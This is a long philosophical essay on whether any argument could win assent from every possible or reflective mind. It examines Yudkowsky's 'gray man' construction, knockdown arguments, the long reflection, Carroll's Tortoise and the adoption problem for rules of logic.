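# Whether any argument could compel assent from every possible reflective mind

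## What it means for an argument to compel every mind

A universally compelling argument is a single argument that would win assent from every mind in some stated class, meaning that each mind would come to believe its conclusion. Philosophers have long asked whether any such arguments exist. Bertrand Russell began *The Problems of Philosophy* by asking whether any knowledge is so certain that no reasonable person could doubt it, and Nathan Ballantyne's *Knockdown Arguments* (2013) traces questions of that kind back to Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant.

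Defenders of rational convergence hold that minds that reason well enough for long enough reach the same conclusions, at least about logic and perhaps about morality. Many Kantian philosophers also hold constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what acting is. By contrast, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. Judging between the two sides is hard without first settling what "compel" and "every" mean, because each word has several senses, and a claim that is obviously true in one sense can be obviously false in another.

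### Causes and reasons

An argument is causally compelling if it causes a mind that understands it to accept it. It is rationally compelling if a mind cannot reject it without breaking a standard of good reasoning. We can test whether an argument is causally compelling by presenting it and observing whether people accept it. This test can't show whether the argument is rationally compelling, because those who accept it and those who reject it may both be reasoning badly.

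Ballantyne reaches the same distinction by trying to define a "knockdown" argument. One candidate definition is sociological: an argument is knockdown if all the experts accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. Ballantyne rejects it because experts who share a bias might all accept a terrible argument, while a single expert who misjudges a good argument, or has never heard of it, would disqualify it. Ballantyne settles on a definition based on rationality, under which an argument is knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt having understood it, would be strongly irrational not to accept its conclusion. Without the word "strongly", feeble arguments would count as knockdown, because it is slightly irrational to dismiss even a feeble argument for no reason.

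An argument can meet this definition even if its conclusion is false, because what is rationally compelling depends on the evidence available. Before 1905 the best physicists agreed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous ether. The ether does not exist, but Ballantyne thinks it plausible that they had knockdown arguments for its existence.

The theorists of rhetoric Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca drew a similar distinction decades earlier. They called argumentation "persuasive" if it is presented as valid only for a particular audience and "convincing" if it is presented as able to win the assent of every rational being. Philosophers who address this universal audience know that few people will read them, so the agreement they claim is "a matter, not of fact, but of right" (quoted in *Perelman's Universal Audience*, 2002). That paper also finds the notion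 unstable in practice, because people appeal to the universal audience as a norm but, when a norm offends them, appeal to what every actual human conscience would feel.

An argument's power to cause assent is distinct from its power to justify it. A sound argument may fail to persuade a prejudiced audience. Conversely, an input may produce assent, or some other response, by exploiting a weakness in the mind, whatever the merits of its content. Such an input is called an exploit. Hanna (2014) argues in *Philosophical success* that philosophers should not count exploits as successes, because convincing people through their incompetence or biases does not show that an argument could give them knowledge. Yudkowsky, who regards minds as entirely physical systems, describes compulsion as "a property of minds that process arguments" and denies that it is a property of arguments. This seems plainly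 right about causal compulsion, but a defender of rational convergence can grant it and still hold that some refusals to assent are mistakes.

### Believing and being moved

Assent is also distinct from action. Someone may come to believe that stealing is wrong and go on stealing. An amoralist sincerely makes moral judgments but is indifferent to them, and philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible. Internalists about moral judgment say that anyone who believes an act is wrong is necessarily somewhat averse to it, while externalists deny that the link is necessary. According to the Humean theory of motivation, belief never moves anyone without a desire or similar state alongside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this theory as probably still the dominant one.

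The opposite extreme is the view, which J. L. Mackie found in Plato, that anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. According to the same entry, contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that a grasp of morality overrides every other motive. Moral realists, who think that some moral judgments are true, do not need this idea, since they can allow for weakness of will and for minds whose makeup prevents moral facts from motivating them.

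Even if some moral argument won assent from every mind, not every mind might act on it. If internalism is true, meaning that moral beliefs motivate by themselves, assent makes action more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, points out that if internalism is true, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the moral truth. It suggests that this may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity.

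### Which minds "every" covers

The widest class in the dispute is all possible minds. A possible mind is any physically possible system that represents the world and draws conclusions, whether or not it exists. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote of "the space of possible minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in it Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind that anyone might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes all the humans who have ever lived as a single tiny dot in this space.

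A narrower class includes only minds that meet some standard of rationality. That standard might require logical consistency alone, or it might also require that a mind treat evidence sensibly.

The third class consists of minds that share a cognitive architecture, the built-in structure by which a mind takes in and processes information. Humans with intact brains form such a class. Because these minds share a structure, an input designed against one might also work on another, which is called transfer.

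The class of all possible minds includes all humans and all minds that reason well. These two groups overlap only partly, since some humans reason badly and a mind quite unlike a human one might reason well. An argument that persuaded every possible mind would persuade every human, so if even one human understands an argument and still rejects it, the argument does not causally compel all possible minds.

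One simple argument that the Earth is round uses photographs taken from space. Photographs from many directions all show a circular outline, and only a sphere has a circular outline from every direction. So the Earth is approximately a sphere.

The argument does not convince every possible mind. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from before seeing the evidence in question. One possible mind starts by assigning zero probability to the photographs being genuine, so each new photograph only raises its estimate of how many forgeries are in circulation.

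Whether an argument compels every rational mind depends on the standard of rationality. If the standard is only consistency, the mind that believes the evidence is forged counts as rational, since it denies a premise without contradicting itself. The argument then does not compel every rational mind. If the standard instead rules out dismissing a mass of independent evidence without grounds, that mind no longer counts as rational, and every mind that does will assent once it has considered the argument. But anyone can make this claim trivially true by refusing to call a mind rational until it agrees. The claim is only worth making if one can defend the standard without mentioning the argument it is meant to support.

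Among humans, the argument persuades nearly everyone, but not everyone. In a passage that Ballantyne discusses, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen observes that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever, seem sincere, and know all about the photographs. He calls them "intellectually perverse". If he is right, the argument is still rationally compelling, but it is causally compelling only for nearly everyone. How many humans an argument compels is an empirical question, and the answer is usually "nearly everyone" at most. Yudkowsky leaves room for sequences of arguments that would compel "any neurologically intact human". Such arguments could matter a great deal in practice, but he regards compelling every human as philosophically very different from compelling every possible mind.

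Van Inwagen did not treat every dissenter this way. Church's Thesis is roughly the claim that a certain mathematical definition captures everything a mechanical procedure can compute, and he once believed there was a proof of it strong enough to convince any rational person. He stopped believing the proof was that strong when he learned that László Kalmár, an authority in the field, had doubts about it, because he was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational. Kalmár and the flat-earthers both refused an argument they understood, so distinguishing the two cases requires a further judgment about who reasons well.

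### One argument for all, or one for each

Fix a conclusion, *p*. Let *A* range over arguments for *p* and *m* over the minds in some class. Three claims about them sound alike:

- **A master argument exists:** ∃*A* ∀*m* (*A* would persuade *m*). One and the same argument persuades every mind.
- **Every mind is persuadable:** ∀*m* ∃*A* (*A* would persuade *m*). For each mind there is some argument that persuades it, perhaps a different one each time.
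- **The minds converge:** ∀*m* (*m* comes to believe *p*), by whatever route.

"There is an argument that would persuade every mind" and "for every mind, there is an argument that would persuade it" differ in the order of their quantifiers. The first implies the second, but not the reverse. Similarly, every lock in a city can have a key that opens it without any one key opening every lock.

Joining the arguments that compel individual minds into a single long argument could work for a handful of minds, as long as no part written for one of them put off another. For infinitely many minds, the joined argument might never end. Limiting the size of the minds hardly helps. If a trillion bits are enough to specify each mind, there can still be two to the trillionth power of them, a number about 300 billion digits long, and no trillion-bit mind could read an argument with a separate passage for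 each.

Political philosophers face a version of the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out the principle that a coercive law is justified to a public if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Consensus theorists want a reason that everyone can share, while convergence theorists let each person have a separate one. For example, if one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, both endorse a trade without sharing a reason or even knowing the other's. These theorists are asking what justifies a law rather than what would persuade people of a belief, but the distinction between shared and separate reasons applies to both questions.

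Even if every mind could be persuaded of the same conclusion by some argument or other, they might not all come to accept it. A mind may never encounter the argument that would persuade it. It may also be open to a different argument for the opposite conclusion, in which case its final belief depends on the order in which it encounters them. If most minds could be persuaded either way, the fact that some argument would win each of them over would mainly be evidence of how pliable they are.

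People can also converge on a moral view without a compelling argument. Forethought gives the example of Mormon polygamy. The Mormon Church endorsed the practice until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. The pressure seems to have been the main cause of this change. Widespread agreement is therefore weak evidence that an argument, let alone a single argument, produced it.

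### Which refusals count

A mind counts as a counterexample to the claim that an argument compels every reflective mind only if it has encountered the argument, understood it, and had time to think about it. Forethought gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If the priest rejected the case for online privacy, that would reveal almost nothing about the case itself, because the priest would lack so much of the background it relies on.

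Understanding an argument does not guarantee assent either. Ballantyne describes a thinker, Claire, who understands a knockdown argument but then comes to believe, mistakenly but with excellent reason, that she has taken peyote. Because she knows how the drug affects thinking, she doubts that she has understood the argument and withholds assent. Her response is rational, and it does not reveal a flaw in the argument.

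Hanna examines van Inwagen's ideal debate, which removes such obstacles by stipulation. Two opponents argue before an audience that starts out neutral, and everyone has unlimited time to think and the highest degree of intelligence, skill and objectivity. An argument succeeds if its proponent could use it to convince the audience. Van Inwagen thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion would succeed. Hanna replies that this depends on the audience's standard of proof, because an audience that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt will reject arguments that would convince one that requires only that the conclusion be more likely true than not.

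Conditions like these are fair, but they can be abused. If the only sign that someone has understood an argument is that they accept it, no refusal will ever count against the argument. Understanding needs a separate test, such as whether someone can restate the premises, say what would follow if they were false, and answer the obvious objections. Some flat-earthers could presumably pass this test on the arguments for a round Earth and still reject them.

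The question is usually about reflective minds, which can examine and revise their own beliefs, values and ways of reasoning. Reflection matters because it can lead a mind to accept an argument it had rejected because of an error it hadn't noticed. A reflective flat-earther might ask why they trust photographs as evidence about everything except the shape of the Earth. But a mind can inspect itself only with the methods it already has. Yudkowsky points out that when an AI reviews its own source code, the reviewer is still the mind its programmers made, working as they designed it. If a mind's methods of review share the fault under review, reflection may not correct it.

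### The long reflection

These distinctions have a practical use in the "long reflection", a proposal for humanity's future that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. They would do this before making irreversible choices, such as how to use the resources of other star systems. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* gives estimates of its length ranging from centuries to millions of years. According to the same page, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that making the world safe enough to reflect in would itself require large irreversible decisions, including ones about global government and space settlement. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible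 form of a broader goal, "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future but does not yet know what that future is.

The people in a long reflection would mostly share one cognitive architecture, and they would spend a very long time exposed to arguments from one another and probably from AI advisers far more capable than they are. This exposure serves the reflection's purpose if the arguments that win assent are mostly the ones that deserve it. Otherwise, a single argument that exploits a flaw in the shared architecture might lead to capture, a state in which nearly everyone holds a view and there is no longer a working way to reconsider it. Forethought raises the possibility of ideas so potent that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them, and which then discourage any further change of mind, and compares them to "epistemic black holes". Such an idea would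 not have to persuade every possible mind, only most participants before they made their irreversible choices.

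## The argument that some possible mind rejects any given argument

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives two separate arguments that every argument, however good, would fail to persuade some possible mind. One relies on the enormous number of possible minds and establishes very little. The other describes how to build a near copy of a mind that assents, changed so that the copy does not. This second argument is much stronger, though it counts less against claims about reflective minds than against claims about minds in general.

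### Counting minds

Yudkowsky had set out the count a day earlier, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). It covers only minds that can be described in a trillion bits or less, of which there could be about two to the trillionth power. A claim that all of these minds share some property has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has the property has that many chances to be true. The claim that argument *A* persuades every mind is therefore very probably false. Arbital's softer version uses a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of a trillion bits, and concludes only that universal claims are "much more dubious" than claims about at least one mind.

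The number of minds looks decisive because of a calculation that Yudkowsky leaves implicit. Suppose each of *N* minds independently has a small chance ε of rejecting *A*. The chance that all of them accept it is (1 − ε)^*N*, or roughly e^(−ε*N*). Even if ε is only one in 10^100, ε*N* is enormous when *N* is two to the trillionth power, so the chance of unanimity is practically zero.

This argument works only if the minds respond independently. If a single fact settles how all the minds respond, the chance that any of them rejects *A* is ε, no matter how many minds there are. Such a fact would exist if being a mind, or understanding *A*, guaranteed the response. Some generalizations about the whole class are true even though they have two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Every mind in the class represents the world, because nothing else counts as a mind. None of them starts out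 knowing a patternless string of two trillion bits by heart, because the string would not fit in the mind's description. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same point by noting that counting chances to be false would also lead us to doubt that all the whole numbers from one to a trillion are positive.

Estimates of how unlikely evolution is can go wrong in the same way. As segyges points out in *counting arguments and ai*, these estimates depend on treating every protein and body part as unrelated to every other, but hands and feet have basically the same bones, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar.

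A critic in a later forum discussion first objected that the premise that generalizations over all minds are unlikely to be true undermines itself, because it is also a generalization over all minds. The critic withdrew this objection, since the premise is about claims, not minds. The critic then offered an analogy with prime numbers. Nearly all primes are odd, and 2 is a prime, but nobody should conclude that 2 is odd. Likewise, perhaps most properties fail to hold of every mind, but someone who thinks a particular argument compels every mind did not pick that property at random. Another participant conceded that the count of possible minds refutes nothing, and said that it is only a reason for people not to believe they have a universally compelling argument without good grounds.

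That verdict seems right. Even the warning depends on the assumption that the space of designs contains many minds, which another reader doubted. Leading AI experts once thought that programs built from Boolean symbolic logic were the most promising place to look for artificial minds, but this reader suspected that the vast space of such programs contains none.

Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* claims only that there is a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". A defender of rational convergence can also reply that, for some arguments, "understands it, reflects on it and still rejects it" is not a consistent description of a mind. Answering this reply would require describing such a mind, because counting possible minds cannot show that the description is consistent.

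### The little gray man

For any argument *A*, Yudkowsky's construction describes a possible mind that rejects it. He starts with a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts at time *T*, indicating that the mind has just accepted *A*. He then imagines a very similar system with a trapdoor under the transistor. At time *T*, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which indicates non-assent. The laws of physics allow this, since the gray man is another part that the builders put in. For *A* to persuade this system too, something that nobody built would have to intervene, which Yudkowsky pictures as a little blue woman who climbs out of nowhere and strangles the gray man.

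One reader asked how the gray man differs from the blue woman, since someone could also build a system with a blue woman in it. That is possible, but a universally compelling argument needs a blue woman in every possible system, so one system with a gray man is enough to defeat it.

The recipe works for any argument. If no mind accepts *A*, then *A* was never universally compelling, and if some mind does accept it, we can patch a copy of that mind to reject it. So no single argument persuades every possible mind. It does not follow that any mind is beyond persuasion, because a copy patched to reject *A* may still accept a different argument for the same conclusion. To prevent that, its builders would have to make it reject the conclusion itself, whatever the argument.

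Yudkowsky thinks people find this result surprising, or even horrifying, because they picture a ghost in the machine. They imagine that a mind's code is a set of instructions given to a servant with some core of reasonableness, who can review the code and refuse it. A valid argument would then persuade the servant even if the code were against it. Yudkowsky replies that there is no servant, because "the code is the AI". He gives the same reply to anyone who wants an argument that starts from no assumptions, saying that a mind stripped of every assumption would be a rock rather than an ideally open-minded philosophy student.

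This may well explain why some people believe in universal arguments, but it is no reason to think that everyone who does is making the mistake. Someone can regard minds as wholly physical and still hold that any system organized well enough to reason must respond to certain arguments, much as any working bridge must carry its own weight, whatever its design.

The patched system may just be broken, rather than disagreeing with *A*. Michael Vassar, commenting on the essay, imagined an upload of himself (a copy of his mind running on a computer) attached to a voice-recognition device. Whenever the device hears someone ask whether the sky is blue, it resets the upload to the state it was once in after hearing "is the sky green". Vassar would call the upload a mind and the device something outside it. By the same reasoning, the gray man is outside the patched system's mind and interferes with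 it, even though the builders put him inside the same casing.

The answer depends on which parts of the system the transistor affects. A belief supports further conclusions, shapes expectations and guides action. If the gray man changes only the final report, the rest of the system still uses *A*'s conclusion, so the mind believes the conclusion despite what it reports. If the transistor acts before the conclusion can have any of those effects, the mind accepts the premises and the steps but fails, for no reason, to believe the conclusion.

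A reflective mind could notice that it rejects *A* even though it has accepted a thousand other arguments of the same form and can find nothing wrong with this one. It can put *A* into other words, ask a colleague to check it, or inspect its own circuits. If it finds the trapdoor, it will presumably remove it, since nothing it believes or values gives it a reason to keep it. The bare gray man is therefore a decent counterexample to the claim that *A* persuades every possible mind, but a poor one to the claim that *A* persuades every reflective mind that has enough time.

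The builders can protect one patch with another. A second gray man could falsify the results of the inspection, and a third could suppress any curiosity about them. Yudkowsky's view that a mind reviews itself only as its makers designed it to allows for this. But a mind that can't see a discrepancy in its own circuits, can't follow a colleague's restatement and doesn't wonder about either has lost a good part of what made it reflective. How much it must lose probably depends on *A*. A mind could be permanently wrong about the number of moons around a distant planet and reason normally about everything else, but an inability to accept a basic rule of arithmetic would be hard to keep from affecting its other reasoning.

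### A refusal that survives reflection

A dissenter with no gray man in it would be more troubling. Recall the mind that starts out certain that every photograph of the Earth from space is a forgery. It fully understands the argument from the photographs and rejects only the premise that they are genuine. If asked to examine its starting assumption, it reviews its record and finds that, as far as it can tell, it has been right about every photograph. It decides that it was lucky to start with such a reliable assumption, and keeps it.

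The mind has reasons for its refusal, bases expectations on it (it expects to catch forgers), and endorses it after examining where it came from, so the refusal is not a mechanical fault like a stuck switch.

Such a case needs more than the gray man did. The argument must contain some premise or step that a mind can deny while understanding the whole argument. The denial must also fit the mind's other beliefs. If our photograph sceptic trusts what it sees of ships on the horizon and of the Earth's shadow during lunar eclipses, it will soon have other grounds for thinking the Earth is round. It can then accept the conclusion while refusing this argument for it, or extend its suspicions to sailors and astronomers. Finally, the mind must approve of its methods of review when it applies them to themselves.

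That last condition makes some difference. *Circular Reasoning* (2024), an essay on whether beliefs can support themselves, points out that some belief systems contain contradictions that a believer can find using only the reasoning the system approves. A believer who finds one should give the system up, and one who looks and finds none has gained a little evidence in its favour. Such reflection would rule out careless dissenters, but not a conspiracy theorist whose beliefs are consistent.

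The serious question is whether a dissenter of this sort exists for every argument. Yudkowsky's construction doesn't answer it, because the gray man doesn't deny anything. Such a dissenter surely exists for arguments about photographs, but it is much less obvious that one exists for an argument whose every premise a mind must rely on to reflect at all. Defenders of rational convergence have to hope that such arguments exist and that some of them have interesting conclusions.

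### Which minds count as sane

Many readers thought the whole essay trivial. One was puzzled by the suggestion that anybody had ever believed an argument could convince every mind, since we meet irrational people every day. This reader thought the claim worth attacking was that some arguments would compel any *sufficiently rational* mind, and that the example of a gray man does not count against it. Another reader answered that few people claim their arguments should convince absolutely anyone, but most argue as if they did.

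Yudkowsky was writing against real opponents, who expected any advanced AI to discover the true morality for itself, so that nobody would need to program it in. He mentions a novelist who devoted tens of pages of a book to a morality that must persuade any AI. But these people were making a prediction about very intelligent machines. Refuting it requires a highly intelligent mind that rejects the moral argument, and a mind with a trapdoor under one transistor is not obviously highly intelligent. The triviality objection seems correct to me about the construction as it stands, because the construction defeats a claim that hardly anyone would defend once they had heard it stated.

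Restricting the claim to sane minds raises its own problem, which readers debated in the comments on Chris Hallquist's forum post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013). One commenter proposed that all sufficiently sane and intelligent minds would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as rough approximations. Another replied that "sane" here seems to mean only that a mind draws the inferences we draw and learns from experience as we do. That would make the claim trivially true, and one could show in the same way that every sane mind likes ice cream. Yudkowsky had anticipated this move, remarking in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that one can always declare anything that thinks differently to be "by definition" not a mind.

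The best attempt to avoid the circularity defined a sane mind as one with a sufficient tendency to draw true inferences from a sufficiently wide range of evidence. This definition doesn't mention any particular argument or rule. We predict that sane minds will use modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", because we believe it leads from truths to truths. In an impossible world where the rule failed, a sane mind would not use it.

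I think this answers the charge of circularity, but we still have to use our own judgment about what is true when we decide which minds are sane. That isn't much of a problem in physics, because a mind that gets physics wrong will mispredict things that we and it can both observe. It is a serious problem in morality, as soon became clear in the same discussion.

The test case was a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. One participant asked whether a machine that was superb at science but missed the moral truths, if there are any, wouldn't count as insufficiently sane. Another answered that the machine knows what is moral but doesn't care. On that reading, it assents to the moral argument without being moved by it, so it isn't a dissenter. A third participant objected that "moral" means roughly "what one should do". If so, a machine that thinks it should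 make paperclips is as mistaken as a creationist is about the Earth.

A further comment suggested that the word "morality" is ambiguous. If humans had only ever spoken one language, called "the Language", and aliens arrived who communicated in quite different sounds, the aliens would have a language but not the Language. Similarly, "morality" may mean human values in particular, in which case the paperclip maximizer can know all about it, or values of any kind, in which case it has a morality of its own. Neither reading makes it mistaken. It would be mistaken only if there were moral truths that bind it whatever it values. The parties disagree about whether there are any, and a standard of sanity based on truth can't settle that disagreement.

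### Success as the standard

Another proposal is to set truth aside and judge a mind by how well it does in the world. A mind that doesn't want to die, knows that a certain drink will kill it, and concludes that it should have the drink would soon die if it acted on that conclusion. If we count only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, meaning that they get what they want more often than they would if they didn't want it, agreement starts to look likely again, at least about mathematics.

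Phil Goetz took this further in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, arguing that the real world restricts which minds are possible. It restricts them more if they have to look after themselves, and more still if they compete for resources or evolve in a society of such minds. Under those constraints, he argued, sufficiently intelligent AIs might differ from one another less than humans do. A more recent commenter on the same page draws on machine learning to argue that a system able to carry out general tasks needs an accurate, compressed model of the world, so it will tend to believe that the sky is blue if there is plenty of evidence for it.

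With this standard, we can check whether a mind succeeds without first asking whether it accepts our argument. But the standard also has two faults. The first is that a system can succeed without reasoning. One participant suggested defining sanity as being effective enough to threaten one's values, and noted that the flu virus would qualify. Another objected that the virus can't learn mathematics. We can fix this fault by also requiring the system to be a mind.

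The other fault, which is harder to repair, is that a mind sometimes benefits from refusing a good argument. Upton Sinclair observed that someone whose livelihood depends on missing a point will usually miss it, and people often gain friends or standing by ignoring an unpopular truth. A mind that never used modus ponens would presumably not last long, but one that suspended it on a single convenient topic might do very well. A mistaken belief harms a mind only when the mind acts on it and the action goes wrong. We should therefore expect successful minds to agree about arithmetic and the behaviour of falling rocks, but we have much less reason to expect agreement about distant galaxies or what is ultimately worth wanting. The paperclip maximizer, for example, succeeds whenever it makes a paperclip. The comment about machine learning accepts this limit, since it predicts that advanced AIs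 will know what humans value, but not that they will share those values as a result.

Some participants pointed out that AI researchers don't pick designs at random from the space of possible minds. They try to build rational systems that can learn, and a successful project would produce a system open to argument. Others replied that researchers may not get the kind of mind they aim for, and that an AI can be excellent at working out which actions lead to which outcomes without treating its goals as open to argument. Both points seem right. They make a persuadable machine more likely than the count of bit strings would suggest, but they don't rule out unpersuadable ones.

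### Mathematics and science too

Hallquist wrote the 2013 post partly in response to people who took Yudkowsky's thesis as a decisive refutation of moral realism. One commenter had accepted that there are no universally compelling arguments in morality and was astonished to hear that the same goes for mathematics and science. But it must, since the gray man can reject an argument on any subject. Some possible minds would go on believing in young-earth creationism whatever the evidence, and Hallquist thinks they need not be strange in other respects and might get along well in the world.

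Yudkowsky's thesis rules out moral truth only with the added premise that if there is a fact about some matter, then some argument about it would persuade every possible mind. The age of the Earth is a counterexample, since there is a fact about it that the incorrigible creationist mind will never accept. The premise is therefore false, and the inference to the denial of moral truth fails. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since he says that objectivity cannot depend on persuading every physically possible mind.

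This defence of moral realism is meant to show only that one popular objection proves too much. A sceptic in the forum discussion suspected the argument was that, since induction and logic seem objective without any ultimate justification, unjustified moral beliefs must be objective too. That would be a terrible argument, and the realist they were replying to disowned it. There may be better objections to realism. A mind could get all of science right and still want nothing but paperclips, but it could not get all of science right while denying the age of the Earth. Hallquist suspected that people were really bothered by the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and not by the existence of stubborn minds.

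The comparison with mathematics is also only as good as its examples, and a creationist who ignores evidence is an easy case. Hallquist's boldest example is a mind that does not recognize modus ponens. He relies here on a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise grants Achilles every premise he asks for but still declines to draw the conclusion.

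## Rules of inference that cannot be supplied by argument

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in *Mind* in 1895, Achilles fails to persuade the Tortoise however many premises he adds. The story suggests that arguments work only on minds already disposed to make certain inferences. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction with the same title, note that the piece drew no response in Carroll's lifetime but is now a classic in the philosophy of logic.

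### The Tortoise and the notebook

The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two steps from the first proof in Euclid, along with their conclusion:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that a reader could grant that Z follows from A and B but not accept Z, because he doubts A or B. They agree that another reader could accept A and B but not grant that Z follows. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and force it, by logic, to accept Z.

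Achilles asks it to grant the missing link:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees to C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles now expects the Tortoise to accept Z, since Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is a further claim, and that someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is true. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles threatens that Logic will "take you by the throat". The Tortoise answers that whatever Logic tells it is worth writing down, and Achilles enters the threat in the notebook as E. Months later Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and expects several million more.

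Achilles needs the rule modus ponens. Let P be "A and B are true" and let Q be Z. Once the Tortoise has granted C, it accepts both P and "if P then Q", which is all the rule requires for concluding Q, but it doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles responds by describing the inference in a sentence and asking the Tortoise to accept that sentence.

Adding a description of the inference as a premise doesn't help, because the longer list of premises needs an inference of its own. Let Γ₀ be the list containing A and B. At each stage *n*, Achilles adds the sentence "if everything in Γₙ is true, Z is true" to form Γₙ₊₁. Z follows from every list after the first by a single application of modus ponens. The Tortoise still has to make that inference after a thousand additions, and infinitely many would only give it more sentences to accept.

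Adding modus ponens as a general premise would not help either. Even if the Tortoise accepted that, for any P and Q, Q is true whenever P and "if P then Q" are both true, he would still have to apply this premise to the triangle and then infer the conclusion.

Achilles confuses a rule with a belief. Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, says that a rule of inference corresponds psychologically to a pattern of transitions between beliefs, and that no set of beliefs, even an infinite one, amounts to such a pattern. Achilles could have defended the argument well by refusing to write down C and saying that the argument from A and B was already complete, but this would not have persuaded the Tortoise.

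The Tortoise is not a very good example of a mind that lacks basic rules, though. It believes that whatever Logic tells it is worth writing down, notices that Logic has just told it something, and concludes that Achilles should write that down. This is a good inference from a general statement to a particular case. The Tortoise can evidently reason when it wants to, so a better test would be someone who wants to follow the argument but can't.

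### The raven in the box

Saul Kripke described such a person in lectures he gave in 1974. He was arguing against W. V. O. Quine's view that the laws of logic are hypotheses we could revise in light of experience, as we revise physics. Hilary Putnam had proposed such a revision, giving up a classical law of logic to make sense of quantum mechanics. In *The Question of Logic*, Kripke (2024) argues that we can't adopt a logic as we adopt a scientific theory, because we need logic to work out what any theory implies.

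Quine himself had made much the same point in 1936, when he used Carroll's regress against the idea that logic is true by convention (Cohnitz and Nicolai 2021, *How to Adopt a Logic*). A convention is general, so we need logic to apply it to any particular statement. Kripke thought this objection counted equally against Quine's own later view. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named the difficulty the "adoption problem" in her 2015 dissertation. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Birman (2023) argues that it raises doubts about whether basic logical principles have a fundamental role in our reasoning.

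Kripke's example concerns universal instantiation, the rule that takes us from "all Fs are G" and "this is an F" to "this is G". Carroll's step from A and B to Z has this form. Birman calls the person who lacks the rule Harry. Harry is reasonable and cooperative, and he believes what his teacher tells him.

Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, give a version of the conversation. Harry accepts that all ravens are black. His teacher shows him a closed box, says there is a raven inside, and asks whether it is black. Harry doesn't know. The teacher then offers a new principle, that all universal statements imply each of their instances. Harry accepts it but still can't say what colour the raven is. The teacher points out that Harry's belief about ravens is universal, and that one of its instances is that the raven in the box is black. Harry believes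 the principle but doesn't see why it should imply anything about this raven.

To use the principle, Harry would have to reason as follows:

1. All universal statements imply each of their instances.
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

Applying the principle is itself an inference from a general statement to a particular case, which Harry can't make. His teacher therefore gets stuck at the first attempt, rather than after a thousand and one steps, as Achilles does.

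Modus ponens raises the same difficulty. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, imagines a Harry who can apply general statements to cases but has never used modus ponens. He accepts "it is night" and "if it is night, then it is dark". We tell him that if he accepts any statement x, and also "if x then y", he should accept y. He applies this correctly, and so believes that if he accepts those two statements, he should accept "it is dark". He also knows that he accepts them. But he needs modus ponens to conclude from these two beliefs that he should accept "it is dark". Fiore lets Harry recognize the grammatical form of every sentence involved, so poor grammar doesn't explain the failure.

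Fairbank and Hlobil take the claim to be that no argument could get Harry to draw instances. Any such argument would have to start from things he accepts, use only rules he already has, and end with "this raven is black". The claim is not a prediction about what would happen in his brain. Hearing the principle might cause him to start drawing instances, just as a blow to the head might. Some philosophers suspect that Harry is impossible, because someone who can't draw instances doesn't understand "all". Birman replies that this leaves the same problem about how he could come to understand the word.

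### Four theses that cannot all be true

Fairbank and Hlobil restate the problem as a conflict between four theses:

- **Rationality:** Someone rationally adopts a principle only if they could not already infer in accordance with it, and they become able to do so in virtue of accepting it.
- **Inference Dependence:** Accepting a principle can have this effect only through two inferences. One uses the principle as a premise. The other depends on it, and applies the principle to the case at hand.
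- **Fundamentality:** For some principles, the inference that uses the principle as a premise is also an instance of the principle. Only someone who can already infer in accordance with such a "fundamental" principle can make that inference.
- **Logical Choice:** People can rationally adopt any logical principle, including the fundamental ones.

Suppose that Harry rationally adopts a fundamental principle. By Rationality, he could not already use the principle, and accepting it is what enables him to. By Inference Dependence, he must then make an inference that has the principle as a premise. By Fundamentality, he can make that inference only if he could already use the principle, which contradicts Rationality. So if these three theses are true, nobody can rationally adopt a fundamental principle, and Logical Choice is false.

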